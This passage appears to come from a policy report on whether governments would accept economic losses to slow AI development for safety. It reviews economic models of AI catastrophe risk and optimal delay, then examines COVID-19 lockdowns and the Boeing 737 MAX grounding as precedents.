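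By the same arithmetic, a small reduction in risk would justify an ordinary slowdown. In the IMF's harsher scenario for an AI bust, the United States loses 1.8 percent of its output, or about $1,530 per person for each year the loss lasts. At $10 million a life, one year of that loss would be worthwhile if it cut everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 6,500, and five years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 1 in 1,300. Both reductions are small compared with the 5 to 10 percent that AI researchers typically give for the danger, though the $10 million figure may not apply to extinction.

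Jones supports his figures by comparing the risk from AI to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response to the pandemic, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3 percent. He also cites an earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, in which Americans would have paid 28 percent of a year's output to avoid the pandemic altogether.

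The comparison is weaker evidence of what governments would accept, because much of the 4 percent came from individuals who cut back their own activity while people around them were dying. AI has caused no such deaths to frighten people into doing the same. Jones also concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

Even if people value life highly, spending is justified only if it reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes that there is a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

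The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The best share falls to 8.3 percent of output if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if the planner also cares about a future generation as large as the present one. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent. The best share was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did almost nothing to reduce it.

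These figures are budgets for safety work. A slowdown instead gives up output to gain time, which might affect the risk more or less than money would. The figures therefore show how much a government could reasonably pay for a safer outcome, but not that slowing AI would produce one.

### The case for going slowly while the danger is unknown

Jones's planner knows the risk from the start, but a government would have to learn about it along the way. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, studies how fast to adopt a new technology with large benefits and large dangers. According to Jones's summary, delaying adoption can be best when some of the harm is irreversible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds that adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is gradual because society learns about the risks over time.

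An example shows why irreversible harm matters. Suppose a technology would bring $100 billion a year for 20 years if it is safe, but has a 20 percent chance of doing permanent damage worth $5,000 billion. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × $2,000 billion minus 0.2 × $5,000 billion, or $600 billion. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is worth 0.8 × $1,900 billion, or $1,520 billion, so waiting is better even though adopting now would also bring a net gain on average. If people could undo the damage for $250 billion, adopting now would be worth $1,550 billion, more than waiting.

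In practice, evidence usually arrives gradually. Each year without a disaster makes a hidden danger a little less likely, so the planner can allow wider use of AI over time.

Some dangers appear only when a technology is in wide use, so waiting will not reveal them all. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore models learning both from scaling a technology up, which can't be reversed, and from waiting, which postpones the benefits. In the model, the firm that controls the technology may know more than the regulator does, and it has more to gain from success or less to lose from harm than the public has.

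Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm chooses freely and pays no tax. If the firm always scales up to the cap, the public is exactly as well off as if the regulator had been in charge. A firm that stays below the cap is holding back despite being keener on the technology than the public is, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the public is then at least as well off.

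The cap guarantees the public at least as much in the worst case as any other policy. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace, so the regulator doesn't have to commit to it in advance. But the proof assumes that the regulator's goals never change, and it gives no figure for how tight an actual AI limit should be.

### Gan's model of a risk ceiling with a deadline

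In Li Gan's model of catastrophe risk, a regulator promises that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and that no advance in AI will be delayed by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is there because a rival might otherwise take the lead.

The two promises can conflict. The last and most capable model in Gan's scenario is so dangerous that safety research must halve its hazard almost six times to bring it under the ceiling. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. Development may last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the work would take more than 30 months and no rule could satisfy both.

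Under Gan's proposed policy, a company devotes all its compute to safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute quadruples during that first year, so the company needs only 12.5 percent of its chips to develop at the old pace, instead of 50 percent, and can use the rest for safety.

The policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent figure assumes research is only 69 percent as productive as in the full-speed scenario. If it is equally productive, the risk falls to 2 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

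The five-year loss is only 13 percent, even though customers receive no service at all for the first 30 months, because AI services grow so fast that the later years count for most of the total. Compute meanwhile keeps doubling every six months, which a company could hardly afford with no paying customers for two and a half years.

The results also rest on other people's opinions about the future. The table shows where the main inputs come from.

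| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything | 18 months at full speed | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk if outside assessors cap each company's danger | 40 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | About a year | AI Futures Project's judgment |
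| Number of frontier companies | Three | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Hazard removed by a month of safety research at the usual level | 8.3 percent | Gan's calculation from the judgments above |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Gan's illustrative assumption |
| Compute shares at full speed | 50 percent research, 5 percent safety, 45 percent customers | Gan's illustrative assumption |

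Gan set the productivity of safety research, the most important number in the model, so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, because the AI Futures Project had guessed that a cap on risk would achieve that reduction. The finding that safety research works well therefore follows from this assumed value.

The ceiling is also looser than it sounds. It allows a combined hazard of about 4.9 percent a month for the three companies, which would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted 30 months. The policy is much safer because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period.

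A milder policy in Gan's companion paper takes compute for safety from customers without delaying any advance in AI. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, mostly early on. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts at 25. Gan finds that the least harmful source of safety compute depends on whether the company can switch its research chips to serving customers when development is complete. If it can, customers lose more from delay than from giving up some service during development.

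### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

People whom advanced AI might have saved would also die during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. He argues that building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease than like playing Russian roulette.

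He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, counting only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

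The 97 percent figure refers to average life expectancy, and Bostrom does not present it as a risk the world should take. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later calculations account for this reluctance to gamble, and for safety research that lowers the risk while people wait.

In Bostrom's model, people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 percent would die during a year's delay. If launching AI today carried a 20 percent risk, the delay would have to lower that risk to about 18 percent to save more years of life than it lost. Delay is harder to justify than in Jones's model because Bostrom assumes AI would lengthen lives much more.

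Even so, Bostrom often finds some delay worthwhile, usually of less than ten years. He prefers to reach human-level AI quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years just before using it widely, when researchers can finally study the system they have to make safe. If tests are available, he would use their results to decide when to end the pause. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

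Critics object to the framework more than to the arithmetic. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's argument gives older people more reason to want AI soon, but Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65. In a forum thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would still cite it as an argument for speed. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people should count in ethics, though he does not consider them all that matters.

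Bostrom's choice to count only existing people largely determines the result. He showed in earlier work, which also counted future generations, that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Governments fall between these positions, since they care about their citizens' children but rarely plan for people who may live thousands of years from now.

### Rivals, elections and the people who pay

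These models calculate what a planner should do, which is a poor guide to what a government will do. Jones's planner acts for the whole world and can eliminate the danger, which a single country can't do. If half the extinction risk came from a foreign rival, a country that stopped alone would give up all its extra growth to remove half the danger. In Jones's main example, it should then stop only if the total risk exceeded 3.3 percent a year, twice the limit for the world planner. Gan includes a rival only as a fixed 12-month deadline, so the rival can't speed up in response to a slowdown or agree to join one.

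Elections shorten the period that politicians consider. If a 1 percent risk of extinction is spread evenly over 20 years, only 0.2 percent falls within a four-year presidential term. A president who cared only about that term would pay $20,000 per person to remove the risk, while Jones's planner would pay $100,000. Voters would feel the cost at once and could never be sure that a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. The speed limit proposed by Koh and Sanguanmoo doesn't require a regulator to commit in advance if the regulator's goals stay constant, but an election can bring in a government with different goals.

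The planner's calculations also leave out disagreements between people about how much risk to take. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a person with half the average consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent in return for 10 percent growth, while someone with twice the average should accept at most 0.8 percent. Bostrom likewise expects the old, the sick and the poor to favour an earlier launch.

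Both arguments assume that the gains from AI reach everyone. If the income of an average earner grew by only 2 percent because shareholders took most of the rest, the acceptable risk for that person would fall from 1.7 percent a year to 0.3 percent. Gan's model also leaves out the shareholders, lenders and construction workers who would lose immediately from a slowdown and would have some of the strongest reasons to press a government to end it early.

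## COVID-19: shutting the economy to save lives

In the spring of 2020, governments across the world closed shops and schools and told people to stay home to slow the spread of a new coronavirus. No peacetime government had deliberately stopped so much economic activity before. The shutdowns are the closest test so far of whether governments will give up output to save lives, as the planner in an economist's model would. Most governments did, but they began without knowing how much output they would lose, and fear of the virus would have caused much of the loss anyway.

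### How the shutdowns began

China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that by early March Chinese clinical studies had given other countries a good deal of information about which patients faced the most danger. Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, writes in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that the UK's four governments knew up to 80 percent of people would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. At the 0.9 percent death rate that British modellers assumed in March, that meant nearly 500,000 deaths. The governments still did little in February, which Hallett calls "a lost month".

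In March 2020, Italian hospitals ran out of intensive-care beds, and Italy locked down the whole country on the 9th. In London, the prime minister's advisers drew a graph that showed more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce Covid-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), published by the Imperial College Covid-19 response team on 16 March, forecast about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. Isolating the sick and shielding the old would only halve those numbers. To prevent more deaths, governments would have to suppress the virus until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later. The analysis did not include the economic cost.

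Spain locked down on 14 March, France on 17 March, California on 19 March, the UK on 23 March, and India and New Zealand on 25 March. Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) found that almost 80 percent of the OECD's mostly rich member countries adopted the same five measures within two weeks, and that governments largely followed what other countries had already done. Few officials wanted to move first. According to the BBC, the UK's Covid inquiry found that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containing the virus.

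The US federal government issued guidelines and left the orders to state governors. President Trump hoped to reopen the country by Easter, but he extended the guidelines to the end of April after his advisers forecast 100,000 to 240,000 deaths even with distancing.

The UK had recorded only 335 deaths when it locked down, so its ministers were acting on a forecast. But Italy had already recorded about 6,000, and anyone who doubted the forecast could see Italy's hospitals on television.

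The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that ministers should have acted a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). That number also comes from modelling by the Imperial team. Professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry presented speculation as settled fact (Johnston, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, 2026). The inquiry also found that earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, but this is just as hard to prove.

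Scientists had an effective test by mid-January, but the UK had no widespread testing for months, so the government could not see where the virus was spreading. The COVID-19 inquiry concluded that this made lockdowns more likely, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*.

Ministers knew even less about the economic side when they began the lockdown. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that the department had "no estimated cost of a lockdown" and no way to calculate one beforehand, according to The Independent's *Treasury had no estimated cost of lockdown, says former chief economic adviser*. Three weeks into the lockdown, the UK's official forecaster published a scenario in which output fell by 35 percent in the spring quarter and about 13 percent over the year. The government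 kept the lockdown in place after seeing this estimate.

### How much output fell

World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, according to the IMF. The Bureau of Economic Analysis now puts the US fall at 2.2 percent. The US economy would otherwise have grown by about 2 percent, so the shortfall was roughly 4 percent, the figure Jones uses in valuing the risk from AI. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics records a fall of about 10 percent. Wood and colleagues cite a Bank of England estimate that the disruption was the country's worst for some 300 years.

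Most of the damage came in the second quarter of 2020, when output fell by about 8 percent in the United States and about 20 percent in the UK. Part of the gap comes from statistical methods, because British statisticians count school lessons and hospital operations, which fell sharply. American employers cut some 22 million jobs in March and April. Output returned to its earlier level by early 2021 in the United States and around the end of that year in the UK.

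As a share of the economy, the British loss was more than five times the 1.8 percent that the United States would lose in the IMF's harsher AI scenario. Governments can therefore survive a far bigger loss than an AI slowdown would probably bring. But how much of the 2020 loss governments chose depends on what people would have done without government orders.

### Orders or fear?

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the two causes by comparing nearby businesses under different rules. Their data covered visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020. The data came from location records of nearly 45 million mobile phones, about a tenth of all US devices, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches.

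Many American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, span several counties, and only some of those counties ordered people to stay at home. Two hairdressers a few miles apart would serve similar customers who read the same news and faced much the same outbreak. If only one hairdresser's county had an order, the difference between their losses would measure the order's effect.

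Businesses typically lost most of their customers during the pandemic, whether or not they were under a legal order. Visits fell by more than 60 percentage points overall, and *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) attributes only about 7 of those points to legal restrictions. A shop with 100 customers a day before the pandemic would have had about 47 without an order and 40 with one.

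Other patterns in the data suggest that fear mattered more. Visits began to fall before the orders, they fell further where more people had died, and customers moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, trade recovered only modestly. The orders did shift spending from restaurants and "nonessential" shops to grocers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research update drivers of economic decline*, which covers two later periods, reports an effect of almost the same size, 8.9 percent compared with 7.7 percent in the spring.

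The comparison leaves out anything that affected both sides of a county border. School closures, warnings from the president and a famous employer's decision to send staff home would have reduced visits in both places, so their effects are included in the voluntary fall. An order in one county may also have frightened people in the next. The 7 points are therefore a good estimate of what a local stay-at-home order added, but probably too low an estimate of the effect of everything governments did.

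Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020), in *The Cost of the COVID-19 Crisis*, found a much larger effect. They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans, compared counties that locked down early with those that locked down later, and estimated that lockdowns caused close to 60 percent of the fall in the share of people with jobs. The estimate may be larger partly because they measured employment instead of shop visits, and owners forced to close may dismiss staff they would have kept if business were only slow. Counties that locked down early may also have differed from the others in other ways, which the comparison between neighbours accounts for better. Joyce (2025), in *Economic policy during Covid-19*, an expert report for the UK inquiry, calls the effects of the virus and the restrictions "very difficult to separate".

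Sweden banned large gatherings and moved older pupils to online lessons, but kept shops, restaurants and primary schools open and relied mostly on advice. Denmark closed much more. Andersen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, used bank records from both countries and found that spending fell by about 25 percent in Sweden and 29 percent in Denmark. If, without a shutdown, Danes would have cut their spending as much as Swedes did, the shutdown caused only 4 of the 29 percentage points. Both economies shrank by about 2 percent in 2020.

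Sweden gained little output from staying open, and by the end of 2020 its recorded death rate from COVID-19 was about four times Denmark's and ten times Norway's. But its total excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe. Sweden's commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that the government had been right to rely mainly on voluntary measures, but should have acted earlier and more forcefully in the first weeks.

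If fear caused most of the loss, a government had little to gain by lifting its orders early, because customers would stay away anyway. The NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* concludes this from Goolsbee and Syverson's results. But people are not avoiding AI products out of fear, so almost all of the loss from an AI slowdown would come from the government's restrictions, and lifting them would bring much of the business back.

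### Was it worth the cost?

Economists produced their first estimates within weeks. In *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, Greenstone and Nigam (2020) used the Imperial forecast for the United States to estimate the value of three to four months of moderate distancing, in which sick people isolated themselves, their households quarantined and people over 70 greatly reduced their contacts. They found that this would save about 1.7 million lives by October, including about 630,000 people who would otherwise die because hospitals were full. Using a value of a statistical life that declined with age, they put the benefit at about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per American household.

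Greenstone and Nigam estimated the benefits of distancing but not its costs, and their scenario was milder than the lockdowns that many states ordered. They also compared it with one in which nobody changed their behaviour, although Americans were already staying at home. The $8 trillion therefore includes the value of lives that people would have saved by protecting themselves, even without government policy.

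In *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020), people work and shop less when infections rise, so there is a recession even if the government does nothing. But they consider only the danger to themselves. Suppose a restaurant meal is worth $30 more to a diner than it costs, and the chance of falling ill is equivalent to a loss of $20. She will go, even if her visit also imposes $40 of risk on other people. A restriction that keeps her at home costs her $10 and spares other people $40 of risk. In the model, the best policy makes the recession much deeper and saves about half a million American lives.

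Among later critics, Wood and colleagues subtracted the UK's recorded deaths from the half a million in the early forecast and credited the restrictions with saving at most 300,000 lives. Victims lost about ten years of life on average, so the gain was 3 million years. They put the cost at £1 trillion in extra borrowing and lost activity, or about £333,000 for each year of life saved. The body that approves medicines for Britain's health service usually accepts a cost of up to £30,000 for each year of life.

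| Study | What happens without restrictions | Value of life | Costs included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstone and Nigam | Nobody changes their behaviour | About $4.7 million per death avoided, on average | None | Benefit of $8 trillion |
| Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt | People protect themselves but ignore the risk to others | $9.3 million per life | Lost work and consumption | Strict limits are worthwhile |
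| Wood and colleagues | Half a million people die in the UK | £30,000 per year of life | All extra borrowing and lost activity | Cost is over ten times the limit |

Much of the disagreement is about the value of a year of life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at $250,000, or about £200,000. At that value, the British measures cost 1.7 times what they were worth instead of 11 times.

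The £1 trillion is also too high because it counts some losses twice. If a government borrows £1,000 to pay an idle waiter who would have served £1,000 worth of meals, the country has lost £1,000, not £2,000. And if fear would have kept most customers at home anyway, the restrictions caused only part of the loss. But people who stayed at home out of fear would also have saved lives, so correcting for fear reduces both the loss and the benefit attributed to the restrictions, and could make them look better or worse.

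Researchers still dispute how many lives the orders themselves saved. A review by Herby, Jonung and Hanke concluded that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 percent. The review excluded studies based on epidemic models, and epidemiologists criticised how it selected and weighted its studies. The UK inquiry, by contrast, says the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives.

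Wood and colleagues add that recessions can shorten lives. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of areas in England and the rest widened by the equivalent of 7 to 9 weeks per person. Across the UK that would be 9 to 12 million years of life, several times what they think the COVID-19 measures could have saved. But the British government cut spending for years after 2008, while in 2020 it spent heavily to protect incomes, so the earlier crisis is a poor guide to deaths from the 2020 recession.

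### What made the loss bearable

Governments replaced much of the income that people lost. In the UK, the state paid 80 percent of the wages of employees who had no work to do, up to £2,500 a month, as long as their employer kept them on. This scheme, known as furlough, supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion. The government's support measures came to more than £350 billion in total, about a sixth of what the country produces in a year. Counsel cited the £350 billion figure when questioning Rishi Sunak, the finance minister at the time, at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

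The UK needed a new scheme because its ordinary benefits were low. Joyce explains that a British worker who lost a well-paid job was likely to get the same flat payment as a low earner in similar circumstances, while Canada, Denmark and several other countries replaced more than half of earlier pay for a time. Benefits would have covered little of what people with mortgages spent. Low-paid workers such as cooks and hairdressers were most at risk, because they couldn't work from home and had little money saved.

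Furlough also preserved the ties between workers and firms. A company that dismisses an experienced employee may need months to find and train another, and the employee may have to start again in a more junior job elsewhere. Furlough avoids that loss if the interruption is short, but it keeps workers in jobs with no future if demand has changed for good. As Joyce notes, the right policy therefore depended on how long the pandemic would last, which nobody knew.

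The United States spent more but relied less on keeping people in their jobs. Congress approved about $5 trillion in 2020 and 2021, including three rounds of cheques to households and forgivable loans to small firms. Until the end of July 2020 it also added $600 a week to unemployment benefit, so most recipients got more than their old wages. Americans' disposable income rose by about 6 percent after inflation in 2020, even though output fell.

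Central banks made this borrowing cheap. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and increased its holdings of bonds and loans by about $3 trillion in three months. The Bank of England bought £450 billion of bonds during the pandemic.

With this support in place, the measures were popular at first. A YouGov poll found that 93 percent of British people supported the March lockdown. Fear alone could explain that result, but a dispute in October 2020 shows how much the money mattered. When ministers wanted to close pubs in Greater Manchester, the mayor, Andy Burnham, refused to agree without at least £65 million for local workers and businesses. The government offered £60 million, the talks failed and ministers imposed the restrictions anyway. On 31 October, the day furlough was due to end, the prime minister announced a second national lockdown and extended furlough.

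People paid for some of the pandemic support later, through higher prices. Wood and colleagues argue that creating money while output was falling was bound to cause inflation, which had reached nearly 7 percent in the UK before the war in Ukraine pushed it higher. Broken supply chains also contributed. Voters noticed rising prices everywhere, and a government that wanted to cushion another deliberate slowdown would now face more debt and more suspicion of large payments.

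### How the restrictions ended

None of the UK's governments had a plan for leaving the first lockdown when they entered it. Ministers did not publish criteria for easing it until more than three weeks after it began. On 4 July 2020 England lifted most restrictions despite advice that this was high-risk, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. In August the Treasury paid part of people's restaurant bills to encourage them to eat out. Infections rose in the autumn. Ministers rejected a short early lockdown, and England ended up with longer ones in November and January. Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn by imposing strict local measures quickly.

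The lockdown of early 2021 comes closest to this report's definition of acceptance. By then the government had a year's evidence of the cost of lockdowns. In February it published four conditions for each stage of reopening in England: vaccination was on schedule, the vaccines were working, hospitals could cope, and no new variant had changed the risks. When the Delta variant spread, ministers postponed the last stage from 21 June to 19 July. Vaccines made it much easier to wait, because people could expect the restrictions to end soon.

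The virus continued to disrupt the economy after reopening. As more people got contact-tracing alerts on their phones that summer, about 4.5 million people, 7 percent of British adults, were isolating at home in a single week, according to LBC. Furlough ended in September with more than a million people still on it, and unemployment barely rose afterwards.

American states lifted restrictions sooner. Georgia began reopening in April 2020, and Texas lifted its remaining limits on businesses in March 2021, before most Texans had received a vaccine. The extra federal unemployment benefit fell from $600 to $300 a week, and about half the states stopped paying it before the programme ended in September 2021. Many of their governors argued that it discouraged people from working.

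New Zealand kept the virus out almost entirely for much of the pandemic. A royal commission reported in March 2026 that the country's restrictions had continued for longer than health officials recommended, according to *Covid inquiry says lockdowns went too far* (Lynch, 2026). Auckland spent more than six months in lockdown. The government's NZ$60 billion recovery fund paid for 821 programmes, about half of them unrelated to the pandemic, and contributed to rising house prices and living costs. The commission still judged the country's response one of the best in the world, according to a Guardian report republished by UNMC (2026), an American medical centre. Simeon Brown, a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible for the response, told reporters that "options were available to end restrictions earlier" (RNZ, 2026). He had a political interest in saying so, but the findings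 on timing and spending support him.

The commission's advice for the next pandemic included describing any attempt to eliminate the virus as temporary from the start and designing financial support before the crisis, according to the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*.

China kept its restrictions longest and ended them most abruptly. Its policy of stamping out every outbreak worked well in 2020, when its economy was one of the few to grow, but became far more expensive once the much faster-spreading Omicron variant arrived. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months confined to their homes in the spring of 2022, local governments ran short of money for mass testing, and households received much less direct support than Americans or Britons had. The economy grew by 3 percent that year, compared with a target of about 5.5 percent.

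On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed COVID restrictions for blocking the victims' escape. Protests followed in cities across the country. On 7 December the government dropped most of its COVID rules. Infections were already spreading faster than the controls could contain them, so the protests may only have brought the decision forward.

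Beijing reopened without first protecting old people, which was the obvious condition for doing so safely. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks after reopening, while outside researchers estimated that between one and two million people died that winter.

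## Boeing 737 MAX and deepwater drilling: stopping one industry until it was safe

After accidents, the United States has halted the use of one airliner model and one kind of oil drilling while it waited for safety fixes. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In May 2010 the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month suspension of new deepwater drilling. It lost in court within four weeks, issued a second order, and lifted that order early. The losses were far smaller than those from the COVID-19 shutdowns, and a few companies and their suppliers bore most of them.

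### Two crashes and a late order

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had larger and heavier engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Business Jet Traveler explains that a faulty reading from the sensor that measures the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air could make MCAS force the plane into a dive. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

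The FAA learned of the fault within days. On 7 November it told airlines how their pilots should respond, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December its analysts estimated that an unrepaired fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. They assumed about 4,800 aircraft flying over 45 years, which works out to one crash every three years. A congressional committee made the estimate public a year later. On 10 March 2019, three months after the analysts made it, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, when fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total deaths to 346. Assessors enforcing a risk cap on AI companies would have much less experience to draw on than the FAA's analysts did.

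China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and Indonesia followed within hours. Singapore, Australia, the UK and the European Union acted on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, still said he had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The US order came on 13 March, hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring the MAX (Miller and Gillies, Associated Press, 2019).

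Elwell said new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data had revealed similarities between the two crashes. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), President Trump also changed his mind. He first complained on Twitter that modern aircraft were too complex to fly, without asking for a ban, and then called on the FAA to ground all 737 MAX planes.

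By then much of the loss to Boeing was unavoidable. US airlines flew only about a fifth of the MAX aircraft in service, and Boeing could hardly deliver new ones to countries that had banned them. Boeing recommended grounding all 371 aircraft, partly to reassure passengers, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*. China had the largest MAX fleet, so its airlines lost a good deal, but the manufacturer was foreign. The case doesn't show whether the US government would have been the first to ground the best-selling product of its biggest exporter.

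### What Boeing had to repair

The emergency order took effect immediately. It had no end date and no list of repairs, because investigators did not yet know what needed fixing. The FAA developed the conditions for lifting the order over time and published a draft for public comment in August 2020.

The final version required new software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one, activated MCAS only once for each high reading, and never pushed the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it back up. Boeing also had to separate some wiring and add a warning for when the sensors gave different readings. Airlines had to test each aircraft before it carried passengers, and pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator.

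Boeing repeatedly predicted that the MAX would return sooner than it did. In November 2019 the FAA's new head, Steve Dickson, told his staff to take whatever time they needed, and in December he told Boeing's chief executive that the company's timetable was unrealistic. Boeing then announced that it would stop building the MAX, and its board dismissed the chief executive a week later. Dickson flew the repaired aircraft himself in September 2020, and on 18 November he signed the order for its return. By then the FAA had spent 20 months reviewing the flight-control system.

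American Airlines carried the first US passengers on 29 December. Canada and the European Union allowed the MAX back in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

### Half a point of growth, but for how long?

Grounding the 737 MAX had little effect on US growth at first, because a plane adds to output when Boeing builds it, even if the company then parks it. Eight days after the grounding order, the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli told Fortune (2019) that exports would fall but stocks of unsold aircraft would rise. He said US output would drop by about 0.15 percent if Boeing stopped production.

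Feroli also gave that drop as 0.6 percentage points of growth, which sounds much worse. US statisticians report quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace, so a fall of 0.15 percent in one quarter appears as about 0.6 points. Several forecasts that winter used the same convention.

| Forecaster | Assumption | Points off one quarter's annualised growth | Points off the whole year's growth |
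|---|---|---|---|
| Feroli, March 2019 | Boeing stops production | 0.6 | Not given |
| Capital Economics, December 2019 | Production stops for the first quarter | 0.5 | Not given |
| IHS Markit, December 2019 | Production stops temporarily | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| IHS Markit, later estimate | Production stops until June | Not given | 0.1 |
| IHS Markit, later estimate | Production stops until December | Not given | 0.2 |
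| Steven Mnuchin, January 2020 | Not given | Not given | Up to 0.5 |

Fox Business' *America would hit 3 percent growth without Boeing problems* reports that Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, told a television interviewer that Boeing's troubles could reduce output by "as much as 50 basis points this year". That is half a percentage point, or more than $100 billion. Before the crashes Boeing was building 52 of these planes a month, and at a typical price of about $50 million each, a whole year's production was worth only about $31 billion. Mnuchin may have applied an estimate for one quarter to the whole year. He also had a reason to choose a large number, since his government had promised 3 percent growth and needed an explanation for missing it.

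In December 2019, economists at IHS Markit calculated that the grounding and an earlier production cut had lowered output by about $10 billion, or roughly 0.05 percent of the US economy (S&P Global, 2019). They expected the shortfall to reach $32 billion at an annual rate once production stopped. Even a stop lasting until the following December would have reduced that year's growth by less than the 0.3 percentage points that Capital Economics expects from a pullback in AI investment.

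Nobody can check these forecasts against what happened in 2020, because the pandemic reached the United States soon after Boeing stopped production in January, and output fell so steeply in the spring that the effect of one aircraft can't be distinguished in the total. The pandemic also made the rest of the grounding much cheaper, because airlines had parked thousands of other planes for lack of passengers. The first year of the grounding is therefore the better test of how much loss the government would tolerate, and the FAA kept the plane grounded throughout that year.

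Boeing paid most of the cost of the grounding. In January 2020 it estimated that cost at more than $18 billion, including about $8 billion in compensation to airlines, and reported its first annual loss in more than 20 years. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS, and most of that also went to airlines.

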